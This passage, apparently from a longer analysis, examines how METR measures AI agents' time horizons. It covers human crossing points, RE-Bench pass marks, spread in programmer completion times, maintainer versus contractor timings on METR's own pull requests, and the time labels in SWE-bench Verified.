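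The author thinks even this understates the trend. The denominator in the formula is the difference in steepness between the two curves, so as an agent's curve flattens towards the human one, the denominator approaches zero and t* grows without limit. The author therefore also fitted a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and got September 2026 as the date when AI would surpass METR's baseliners at every task length. A standard statistical comparison strongly favoured the hyperbola over exponential growth, but the author warns that the result depends heavily on which models are included. The steepness of the models' curves has also changed erratically. Extrapolating the steepness instead of the crossing point gives a date of around 2029.

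Claude Opus 4.5 came out when the analysis was mostly complete. Its crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released shortly before it. The author cautions against taking the 444 billion literally. Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of Claude's odds by 0.40, almost the same as the 0.38 for people, so a small change in either value changes the crossing point greatly. These rounded values give about 240 billion minutes, but raising Claude's value from 0.400 to 0.405 gives about 4 billion. Both curves predict almost certain failure at such lengths, so the crossing point doesn't describe work that anyone could do.

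A flatter curve doesn't always mean a better agent, either. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 was a bit less reliable on short tasks than earlier models. METR's curve has only two parameters, so failures on easy tasks tend to flatten all of it, including the part that describes long tasks. An agent can therefore get a later crossing point partly by doing worse at easy tasks.

The main objection is that METR's baseliners had weak incentives to finish. The post acknowledges this but considers an imperfect human comparison better than a threshold with no human basis. To test how much the weak incentives matter, it also models hypothetical people who succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 then falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The projected date at which AI surpasses people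 on tasks of every length moves much less, from September to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is a reasonable assumption for skilled people who have enough time and are paid to finish. If it is about right, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 is well under an hour, while its 50% horizon is nearly five hours. The author concludes from this that METR needs better human data, as METR's critics do from the small number of baselines. For this measure, METR would have to record both how long successful attempts take and how often well-matched people succeed when they have no reason to stop early.

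## RE-Bench and the differences between skilled people

In RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, everyone gets eight hours to score as high as possible. With no target to miss, there are no failed attempts to leave out. There is also no completion time to record, so METR assigns the task length by a rule.

Kwa and colleagues list seven original tasks, each meant to occupy an expert for about eight hours. In two, the participant makes a program run faster, such as a script that fine-tunes a language model. Three others involve a model's prediction error. In one of these, the participant gets a model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) and must restore as much of its performance as possible. The last two tasks are to turn the small model GPT-2 into a useful chatbot and to get GPT-3.5 to solve competition problems in the programming language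 Rust. A program computes every score. For the Rust task, the score is the percentage of problems solved in a set of 175 that the participant has not seen.

Wijk and colleagues, who published RE-Bench in 2024, collected 71 attempts by 61 experts. The experts came from the same pool as HCAST's baseliners, had broadly the same incentives, and were given a full working day for each attempt. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Experts matched or beat the reference solution in 24% of attempts, scored above 0 in 82%, and made no measurable progress in the remaining 18%.

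### What the eight-hour rating measures

To use RE-Bench for time horizons, METR needs a length for each task and a way to count an agent's attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues gave every task a length of 8 hours. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of the people who worked on the task for 7 to 9 hours.

Suppose six people work for eight hours and score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.4. The average is 0.4, so an agent needs 0.4 to pass. Only two of the six people reach that score, because the 1.4 pulls the average up. If the scores were spread evenly around the average, about half would pass.

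The rating therefore means roughly that an agent has done as well as a skilled person does in a working day. Someone who spends the day on an approach that doesn't work still counts toward the average, which lowers it and makes the task easier for agents to pass. On an HCAST task, that person's attempt would be dropped from the data.

The rating does not show how long people need to reach the pass mark. Suppose the average score on a task is 0.38 after four hours and 0.40 after eight. A pass mark of 0.38 would make it a four-hour task and a pass mark of 0.40 an eight-hour task, though hardly any agent would score between the two. When people make most of their progress early, an eight-hour rating overstates the work needed for a nearly equal result.

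The shared 8-hour rating also hides differences between the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's current collection. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 passed one of them every time, another half the time, two a quarter of the time and the last one never. Its average of 40% is close to the 43% that its curve gives for an 8-hour task, but its results on most of the individual tasks were far from that figure.

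Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, passed three of the four tasks that Opus 4.5 had not passed consistently, and passed the fourth in 86% of attempts. When METR removed all tasks with publicly available instructions, including all of RE-Bench, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other models' horizons generally changed by no more than about 10%, and some rose. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. Few other tasks in the collection are as long as those in RE-Bench, so five tasks whose length was set by rule can change a leading model's horizon by hours.

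Two other choices make RE-Bench harder for agents. Participants could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised the human scores and therefore the pass marks. And an agent that scores just below the human average counts as a complete failure. When Kwa and colleagues used raw scores instead of pass or fail results, on RE-Bench and the other tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly 2 hours. They think this version makes better use of the information in RE-Bench but overstates recent models' horizons, because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of 0.5 than to reach a human-level result half the time.

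### How much completion times differ

Differences between people appear in their scores when the time is fixed, and in their completion times when they work until they reach a target. METR estimated how much times vary between people from HCAST tasks that several baseliners had completed. Its model treats each recorded time as the true task length multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for all tasks.

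A standard deviation of 0.78 on the logarithmic scale is a factor of e^0.78, or about 2.2, so about two-thirds of successful baseliners should take between 1/2.2 and 2.2 times the true length. METR gives the range for 80% of them as a factor of about 3 in either direction, though the model's exact figure is 2.7. On a task with a true length of one hour, 80% of successful people would therefore need between 22 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes. If four people succeed, the slowest typically takes about five times as long as the fastest.

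METR has to assume the same spread in completion times for all tasks because four people are too few to measure it for each one. With two people, for example, the estimated standard deviation would be a factor of 2.7 if they took 2 and 8 hours, but only 1.2 if they took 3 and 4 hours. METR found no clear sign that the spread changes with task length.

The 0.78 estimate covers only people who succeeded. Baseliners who would have needed 12 hours mostly don't appear in the data, so the spread among everyone capable of the task is probably larger, especially on long tasks. The spread also reflects luck as well as skill, since one person may have used the right tool the month before and another may have tried the wrong idea first. Someone who repeats a task already knows the solution, so researchers can separate luck from skill only by looking for people who are consistently fast across different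 tasks, but METR's baseliners attempted only about four tasks each.

### The 28:1 programmer

Programmers have argued about such differences since the 1960s. The most famous figure is a by-product of *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which compared how quickly people find errors when they use the computer interactively and when they hand in their program and wait for the results. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one that evaluated algebraic expressions and one that found the way through a maze. They corrected one interactively and the other with a two-hour wait for each run.

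Correction time ran from when the program compiled without serious errors until it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly. Working interactively was faster, but the differences between people were much larger than that effect. On the algebra program, the slowest programmer needed 170 hours and the fastest 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. On the maze program, the ratio was 26 to 1. Sackman and colleagues called this perhaps their most important practical finding and recommended ways to detect and screen out the poor performers.

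However, the slowest and fastest programmers had worked under different conditions. Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, went back to the original data and found that the 170 hours belonged to someone who wrote in machine language and had to wait two hours for each run, with the waiting time counted toward the total. The person who took 6 hours used a high-level language and worked interactively. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed only a 5-to-1 range to the programmers themselves.

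Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reached a higher figure from the same experiment. Separating interactive from delayed work lowers the largest ratio to 14 to 1, and also excluding the programmers who used machine language lowers it to 9.5 to 1. With groups of six people or fewer, such figures depend heavily on who is included. Prechelt points out that the high ratios usually come from a single very slow person.

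The larger problem is comparing the slowest person with the fastest, because the ratio between their times grows with the number of people timed, even when the people are no more different. If the standard deviation is a factor of 2, the slowest of 4 people typically takes about 4 times as long as the fastest. The ratio is about 10 for 12 people and about 32 for 100.

Prechelt therefore recommends splitting the group into a slower and a faster half and dividing the slower half's median time by the faster half's. This is the same as dividing the 75th percentile of the times by the 25th. With a standard deviation of a factor of 2, the ratio is about 2.5 in a large group, and timing more people only makes the estimate more precise. A related measure compares the median of the slowest quarter with that of the fastest quarter.

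He applied these measures to a much larger collection of 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 tasks, gathered from many experiments. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Times varied more when people wrote programs than when they had to understand or change existing ones. They varied little in reviews, where people look for defects in someone else's work. Prechelt suggests that a reviewer can declare the job finished at almost any point, so differences in ability affect the quality of the review more than its duration. RE-Bench is designed so that ability likewise affects the quality of the work more than the time spent on it.

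Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) has an example of both measures on one dataset. Among people who had written the same program in Java, the times ranged from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17. But the 75th percentile was 18.5 hours and the 25th was 7.25, a ratio of only 2.55.

METR's estimate, a standard deviation of 0.78 on the logarithmic scale, can be converted to the same measures. The 25th and 75th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from its middle, so the ratio between the halves is e^(2 × 0.674 × 0.78), or 2.9. The same calculation for the quarters gives 6.0.

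| Data | Slower half to faster half | Slowest quarter to fastest quarter | Slowest person to fastest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sackman and colleagues, recalculated by Prechelt | 2.4 to 7.2 | 4.2 to 8.0 | 12.5 to 14.2 |
| Prechelt's collection | about 2 | 2 to 3 | rarely above 10 |
| Third Bit's Java programmers | 2.55 | not given | 17 |
| METR's baselines, calculated from its estimate | 2.9 | 6.0 | depends on the number of people |

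METR's baseliners thus differ more than the people in most of Prechelt's experiments, even though METR counts only successful attempts. The most likely reason is that the baseliners' backgrounds are more varied. Prechelt's subjects were mostly computer science students with similar training, and he warned that differences might be larger in practice, where programmers' backgrounds vary more. METR's baseliners come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR could not always match them well to their tasks. Prechelt's data may also understate the variation, because in most of the experiments some participants saved time by handing in incomplete or incorrect work.

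Varied professional backgrounds don't always produce a large spread in completion times, though. Prechelt cites a field study by DeMarco and Lister in which 166 professional developers from 35 organisations did the same task at their own workplaces. The slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. So when skilled people are new to a task, it is reasonable to expect the slower half to take 2 to 3 times as long as the faster half. Familiarity with the code can matter far more, as with the bug in METR's analysis software that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

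Prechelt also checked whether people differ more on longer tasks and found no such trend. If anything, the ratio between the halves fell slightly as tasks got longer. This is weak evidence against Witkin's argument that specialists would save proportionally more time on longer tasks. A specialist's advantage could still grow with task length even if people with similar training differed by the same factor on every task.

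### Which average to use

When baseliners' times differ this much, the way METR averages them affects the result. If two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, the arithmetic mean is 5 hours, but the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4 hours. The geometric mean is equally far from both times in relative terms, since 2 hours is half of 4 and 8 hours is double.

In METR's model, the geometric mean estimates the median time among successful people. The arithmetic mean is higher because slow people can take many hours longer than the median, while fast people's times can't fall below zero. If σ is the standard deviation of the times on a logarithmic scale, the arithmetic mean of a very large group is e^(σ²/2) times the geometric mean. For σ = 0.78, this factor is 1.36.

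With few people the difference is smaller, because a small group often includes nobody who is very slow. For n people, the factor is about e^((σ²/2)(1 − 1/n)), which gives 1.26 for four people. This is close to METR's statement that arithmetic means would raise its averages by about 25%. If METR timed more people per task, that increase would grow, up to about 36%.

Both means are valid, but for different purposes. The geometric mean is better for estimating how hard a task is for a typical professional, but an employer who pays by the hour should use the arithmetic mean. If the two people in the example each do the task once, the employer pays for 10 hours, or 5 hours per completed task.

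The distinction affects the paper's comparison of agents' costs with those of a human expert paid $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the successful agent attempts cost less than a tenth of what the human would. If Kwa and colleagues multiplied that wage by METR's task lengths, they used the lower average and underestimated the human cost. Correcting this would increase the agents' advantage, but the correction would still be incomplete because employers also pay for failed human attempts.

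Whichever average METR uses, two people are too few to estimate it precisely. If the standard deviation is again a factor of 2, the geometric mean of two people's times has a standard error of a factor of 2^(1/√2), or about 1.6. For a measured mean of 4 hours, the 68% confidence interval for the true length is then about 2.5 to 6.5 hours, and the 95% interval is about 1.5 to 10.5 hours.

METR's own estimate of the spread is slightly larger than a factor of 2, so the errors are slightly larger than a spread of 2 would give. The error is a factor of 1.7 with two people and 1.5 with four. METR would need about 67 successful baselines to reduce the standard error of a single task length to 10%. Each usable time has cost more than $500, so the baselines for that one task would cost over $33,000.

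### Typical or best

More baselines from the same people would make METR's times more precise, but wouldn't settle which people METR should time. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners.

If top engineers needed half as long for every task, using their times would halve every task length and every time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes instead of 4 hours 49 minutes, with the same successes and failures. The choice of reference group therefore changes what the hours mean, but not how two agents compare.

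The best person is a poor standard because the best of 100 people is faster than the best of 4, so the standard would depend on how many people METR timed. The slowest and fastest programmers are a poor measure of variation for the same reason. A fixed percentile, such as the fastest tenth, avoids this problem. In METR's model, the fastest tenth of successful people need at most 37% of the typical time. But this overstates how fast a top engineer is, because different people are in the fastest tenth on different tasks, some of them by luck. An engineer picked in advance for a strong record would beat the typical time by less on average.

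Kwa and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. On tasks with at least two baselines, they repeated the analysis with the fastest time for each task, then with the slowest. They also tried using only baseliners whose ability they were very confident in. They describe their results as largely robust to these and other changes. However, these tests provide little information about the staff of AI companies. With METR's spread, the fastest of four baseliners usually takes a bit less than half the typical time, but that person still comes from METR's pool and often had a lucky start.

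METR's reference person changes with task length. METR's own employees set the times for tasks that last seconds, and outside professionals set the measured times for longer ones. If the employees are faster than the outsiders, the scale slightly overstates the difference in length between the two groups of tasks. This has little effect on the horizons of recent models, which depend on the longer tasks.

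For most purposes, the typical professional is the better reference. This is the person an employer would otherwise hire, and a handful of baselines can give at least a rough estimate of their time. The choice also fits Richard Ngo's definition, which METR builds on and which requires an AI system to outperform most human experts, but not necessarily the very best.

The main exception is the question AI companies and METR care about most, which is how far agents can take over AI research. There, agents would replace the top engineers in METR's remark, who also know their own code. METR's task lengths are probably too long for that purpose, and a five-hour horizon may correspond to much less than five hours of those engineers' work. METR could measure the difference by timing a few dozen such engineers on tasks its baseliners have already completed.

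## METR's own pull requests, done by maintainers and by contractors

METR wrote most of its tasks so that someone who has never seen the code can do them. Employees mostly work on code they know well, and they may be much faster at it than a newcomer would be. An appendix to Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a small experiment that measured this difference. It compared METR's maintainers with outside contractors and AI agents on real issues (written requests to fix or change something) from one of METR's internal code repositories.

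### The issues and the times

The experiment covered five issues, one of which became two tasks because it contained two unrelated pieces of work. All the issues were recent and internal, so the AI models could not have seen the solutions in training. Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the maintainers took and also had contract baseliners attempt the issues. Three agents using models from 2024 made at least five attempts at each task.

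Each solution was a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before merging it into the shared code. METR's maintainers marked pull requests from people and agents by hand on the same scale. They gave 1.0 or 0.75 to changes they could merge, 0.25 to work that needed small corrections first, and 0 to work that needed a fundamental rewrite. Kwa and colleagues also tried having contractors mark the work, but the contractors' marks correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers.

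| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (mark) | Ratio | GPT-4o, average mark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), average mark | o1, average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | none | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1.0) | 14 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
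| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Issue 1 is about the graph-drawing program that could not find the path for its image. Issue 8 consists of a title and one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." To act on it, a developer has to know that bootstrapping here means randomly redrawing tasks and attempts to calculate METR's margins of error, that METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, and where the code sets those weights. A maintainer made the change in 20 minutes, while the contractor spent nearly two hours on it and the result still needed corrections.

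Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers. It asked for short comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer less than 5 minutes. The contractor needed more than an hour and a half, and the agents failed every time in about 30 attempts.

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The range comes from four tasks with one contractor time each, and the contractor on Issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task. The low end comes from Issue 8, where the contractor's work did not meet the maintainers' standard, so the ratio for acceptable work would have been higher. On the three tasks where the contractor's work was good enough to merge, the ratios were 14 to 19. The maintainers' times are so short that small errors in them would change the ratios substantially. For example, the maintainer's recorded time on Issue 1 was 5 minutes.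 If the true time were 4 minutes, the ratio would be 20, and if it were 7 minutes, the ratio would be 12.

### How the agents compare

Kwa and colleagues found that the agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR's curve gives a rough check. In the 2025 paper, agents' 80% horizons were typically about a fifth of their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of 0.86. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes, the curve gives an 85% chance of success on a 5-minute task and 35% on an 81-minute task. The same calculation for each agent, averaged over the four tasks with both times, gives these results:

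| Agent | 50% horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 min | 76% | 28% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 min | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

All three agents' average marks are clearly closer to the prediction from contractors' times, although an average mark is not quite a success rate. The agents mostly failed at the same issues, so their results are not three independent confirmations. For o1 alone, the maintainers' times predict about four successes on the six tasks, and it could do two. If an agent either can or can't do each task, one with the predicted chances would succeed on two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence against maintainers' times is therefore suggestive but not strong.

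Contractors' times also don't explain which issues the agents could do. The curve gives o1 a 38% chance of success on part 2 of Issue 9, which took contractors 69 minutes, and a 32% chance on Issue 11, which took them 93 minutes. But o1's average score was 0.85 on the first and 0 on the second. Kwa and colleagues observed that the contractors struggled because they didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, while the agents knew these but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. The match between the agents' performance and the contractors' times may be partly a coincidence.

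### Maintainer times on public code

METR later compared an agent with maintainers on public code and got a different result. For its *Research Update* (2025), it gave 18 issues to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and 4 hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The issues came from METR's 2025 randomised trial, which found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. The trial is useful here because the developers knew their repositories well.

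The agent passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of its attempts. Its time horizon on METR's usual tasks is about an hour, so the curve predicts a success rate of about 44% on a 1.3-hour task. The prediction based on the maintainers' times was close to the observed rate, although the margin of error was 19 percentage points either way.

When METR reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, it found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four acceptable.

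The way METR judges the work therefore affects how well maintainers' times predict an agent's success. Maintainers reviewed every submission on the internal issues, so some of the agents' poor results there may reflect this stricter standard rather than unfamiliarity with the code. But the contractors faced the same standard and met it on three of four tasks. METR could separate the two effects by timing contractors on the open-source issues. The trial timed only developers who already knew their repositories, so it can't confirm or correct the ratio of 5 to 18.

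### Why contractors take longer

Kwa and colleagues don't break down the contractors' time, but Issue 11 gives some idea of how they spent it. A maintainer finished the whole job, including the typing, in less than 5 minutes. The contractor must therefore have spent nearly all of their 93 minutes on things the maintainer didn't have to do, such as reading ten unfamiliar files closely enough to describe them.

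Another METR experiment shows how much time searching can add to a task. In one HCAST task, people look for a fact in a collection of research papers. METR replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files names like "final", and stopped telling people which paper to look in. The baseline time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, although the fact was no harder to understand. Someone new to a codebase has a similar problem, since even sensible file names mean little until they know how the parts fit together.

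The same change had the opposite effect on o1, whose success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the file was called "ARA report". The agent often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. So missing information that slows people down doesn't always make a task harder for an agent.

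A contractor also has to spend time setting up the software and data that a maintainer's computer already has. For the open-source issues, METR did this setup in advance so that the agent could start immediately. A newcomer must also learn the project's conventions and guess at unwritten requirements, such as the tests and documentation that the agent left out. Maintainers know from earlier reviews what their colleagues will accept, while a contractor may spend time on details that don't matter or leave out something that does.

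### Familiarity and skill

The maintainers could also have been faster because they were better engineers, but ordinary differences between skilled people are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Based on METR's estimate of how much its baseliners' times vary, the times of two people who succeed at the same task differ by a factor of 13 or more only about 2% of the time. On three of the four internal tasks, the contractor took more than 13 times as long as the maintainer.

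However, that estimate is for METR's contractors, and METR's employees may be faster on any code. They also know the statistics and tools that their analysis requires. The 5- to 18-fold difference combines the effects of familiarity with the code, familiarity with the tools and general ability.

METR could separate the effect of familiarity with its code from that of general ability and knowledge of tools by giving its maintainers and contractors issues from a third repository that neither group knows. If the maintainers were still twice as fast, ability and tools would account for a factor of 2, and familiarity for most of the rest. METR could also time the same contractors again after a month of work on its code to see how quickly outsiders gain the maintainers' advantage.

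The ratio for METR's repository might not hold elsewhere, even if it were measured precisely. Code that a small research team writes for itself can be harder for outsiders to work on than a large public project. METR describes the open-source repositories from its trial as highly structured and well documented, with all discussion in public. A contractor working on those repositories can look up much of what a METR employee would have to explain about METR's own code. In a company with decades of undocumented code, the ratio could be higher than 18.

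The ratio also doesn't apply to METR's ordinary tasks, which are designed to require little context, unlike the internal issues. An employee's advantage over a contractor is probably much smaller on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was measured on them, so dividing it by 5 to 18, which would give 16 to 58 minutes, would correct for a disadvantage that METR had already tried to remove.

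### Which time to use

Suppose an issue takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor three hours, and an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at similar issues. For the same performance, the agent's time horizon is 20 minutes if the maintainer's time sets the task length and three hours, or nine times as long, if the contractor's does.

If the ratio were nine for every task, this choice would not affect the doubling time. But the ratio may well fall as tasks get longer. The contractors all took between 69 and 113 minutes, whether the maintainer had needed 5 minutes or 20, which suggests that they spent much of that time learning the codebase, regardless of the task's length. An extra hour raises the ratio much more for a 5-minute fix than for a week's work. But a longer task may involve more of the codebase and so require more learning. The experiment doesn't show how the ratio changes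 for longer tasks because the only long one, at 235 minutes, has no contractor time.

The argument for contractor time is that an agent normally starts each attempt with as little context as a contractor has on the first day. Contractor time is also easier to measure well, because METR can hire several contractors for the same issue and average their times. A repository may have only two or three maintainers, and once one has fixed the issue, the others may know the solution. METR bases its ratings on the time taken by people with little context, and warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do 8 hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

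*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* responds that people in real jobs probably use context to their advantage, so agreement with the times of people who lack it matters less. That objection is right for work that an existing employee would otherwise do. Joel Becker, who led METR's human baselining, also treated an expert new to a task and someone deeply familiar with the work as different baselines in a 2025 talk, according to a summary by the conference organiser, AI Engineer.

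For an employer, maintainer time determines whether an agent saves any work. Kwa and colleagues note that an agent is only worth using if its total cost, including review, is below the cost of having a maintainer do the job. Their maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review a submission. If an agent succeeds half the time, a maintainer has to review two submissions for each success, which takes 7 minutes. For a bug that the maintainer could fix in 5 minutes, using the agent wastes 2 minutes, even if a contractor would need 81. For a 20-minute issue, the same agent saves 13 minutes. (Easy issues are usually quicker to review, so the loss on the first bug may be smaller.)

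The choice of whose completion times to use may also explain part of a dispute over how agents perform inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart implies, and he attributes the difference to how messy that work is. But if the data use the hours of employees who know the code, the horizons would be shorter than METR's even for equally messy tasks.

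Maintainer time leaves out the time spent becoming a maintainer. If a new employee spends 160 hours learning a codebase and then resolves 500 issues, the learning adds about 19 minutes to each issue, so a 5-minute fix takes about 24 minutes in total. The contractor's 81 minutes are then a little over three times as long, rather than 16 times. An employer who already has an experienced maintainer can ignore the learning time because it is in the past. An employer choosing between a new hire and an agent should count it, as should one whose maintainers are about to leave.

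## Time labels in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real issue in one of 12 public Python projects, such as the web framework Django. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The human times are all estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code a little would take. This puts them somewhere between METR's contractor times and its maintainer times.

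For about a year and a half, AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on this benchmark. OpenAI stopped in February 2026. It explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many of the tasks models kept failing had faulty tests, and that the leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

### How annotators chose a range

OpenAI collected the time labels as a by-product of quality control. The original SWE-bench contained many tasks with vague issues or unfair tests, so OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to check 1,699 of its tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers who had passed an onboarding test checked each task independently. They did not have to be experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know each one.

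The time labels in SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates, not timings of people solving the tasks. Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, annotators read the issue, then the original fix and its tests, and rated the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests. They then estimated how long an experienced engineer who "had a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase" would take to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. They chose one of four ranges and explained their choice.

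The estimate excludes the few hours of familiarisation. It also excludes any time lost to a vague issue, because annotators could assume that someone had clarified what the solution should do. OpenAI noted that the estimates assume the engineer finds the solution, and it expected typical engineers to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks.

*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the labelling took about 2,265 hours, nearly as much as the 2,529 hours of baselines in METR's 2025 paper. But the labelling comes to only 27 minutes per annotator for each task, and annotators presumably spent most of that on the quality questions.

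### How well annotators agreed

OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for the quality questions. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that, for the time estimates, OpenAI used the range most annotators had chosen, or the middle one if all three differed.

Oliva and colleagues used OpenAI's published data to calculate how well the annotators agreed on the quality questions. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.24 for the clarity of the issue and 0.41 for the fairness of the tests, well below the 0.67 usually required. When seven software engineering researchers repeated the procedure on 840 other issues, their agreement was no higher.

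Oliva and colleagues give no such figure for the time estimates. The closest evidence comes from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a related benchmark built from JavaScript projects. Three annotators answered the same time question for 100 other tasks and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, on a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement. Time may be easier to agree on than clarity, since all the annotators see the same fix and can tell a two-line change from a rewrite. But seeing the same fix can also lead them to make the same mistake. If a bug took a day to find but only one changed line to fix, all three might estimate 15 minutes.

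### Checks against other data

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that tasks with longer time labels had larger original fixes. On average, fixes labelled under 15 minutes changed 5 lines, those labelled 15 minutes to an hour changed 14, and those labelled 1 to 4 hours changed 50. This is weak support for the labels, because the annotators could see the fix and OpenAI's instructions gave "changing >100 lines of code" as a sign of a task over 4 hours.

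Agents' behaviour is better evidence, since the annotators could not see it. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that agents take longer and more complicated routes on tasks with higher labels. In one pair of examples, an agent fixed an easy issue in 10 steps and a medium one in 15, after searching more files and writing extra tests. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) compared the labels with how much agents edited and how much they worked to understand the code. Editing and the effort to understand code increase together, so the benchmark alone cannot show which makes a task hard.

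These checks suggest that the labels put tasks in roughly the right order. Calculating a time horizon also requires the labels to be accurate in minutes, which neither lines of code nor the number of steps agents take can confirm.

### What a range costs

METR needed a single time for each task to use the labels in its curve. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two ends of each range, so 15 minutes to an hour became the square root of 15 × 60, or 30 minutes. The table lists these values with each range's share of all 1,699 tasks, as given in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, and the number of tasks in Verified.

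| Label | Share of the 1,699 tasks | Tasks in Verified | METR's single value | METR's timed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 194 | 3.9 min | 8, 26, 67 and 84 min |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 261 | 30 min | none |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 42 | 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 3 | 8 hours | none |

(The 194 matches the count by Vals AI, a company that tests models. OpenAI's announcement gives 196.)

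If a label in one of the two middle ranges is correct, the true time differs from METR's value by at most a factor of 2, and typically by a factor of about 1.5, assuming times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A single timed attempt is less precise, since the times of METR's successful baseliners typically differ from the true task length by a factor of 2.2.

The top and bottom ranges are harder to convert because each lacks a usable limit. METR assumed an upper limit of 16 hours for the top range, which hardly matters because only three tasks fall in it. The bottom range holds 39% of the tasks, and it needs an assumed lower limit because a logarithmic scale has no zero. METR's estimate of 3.9 minutes for this range corresponds to a lower limit of 1 minute. A lower limit of 5 minutes would have given 8.7 minutes, more than twice as long.

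The curve is also poorly constrained because there are so few distinct task lengths. In Verified, 91% of the tasks have a length of either 3.9 or 30 minutes, so an agent's horizon depends mostly on two success rates. Long tasks are rare, even though OpenAI kept as many tasks of over an hour as it could, because only about 12% of them passed the quality check, compared with about 37% of shorter tasks.

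### A doubling time of 70 days

To check whether METR's trend also appeared on tasks METR hadn't written, Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons for six models from published SWE-bench Verified results and the benchmark's time labels. The horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
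|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 18 min | 5.9 min | 3.1 |
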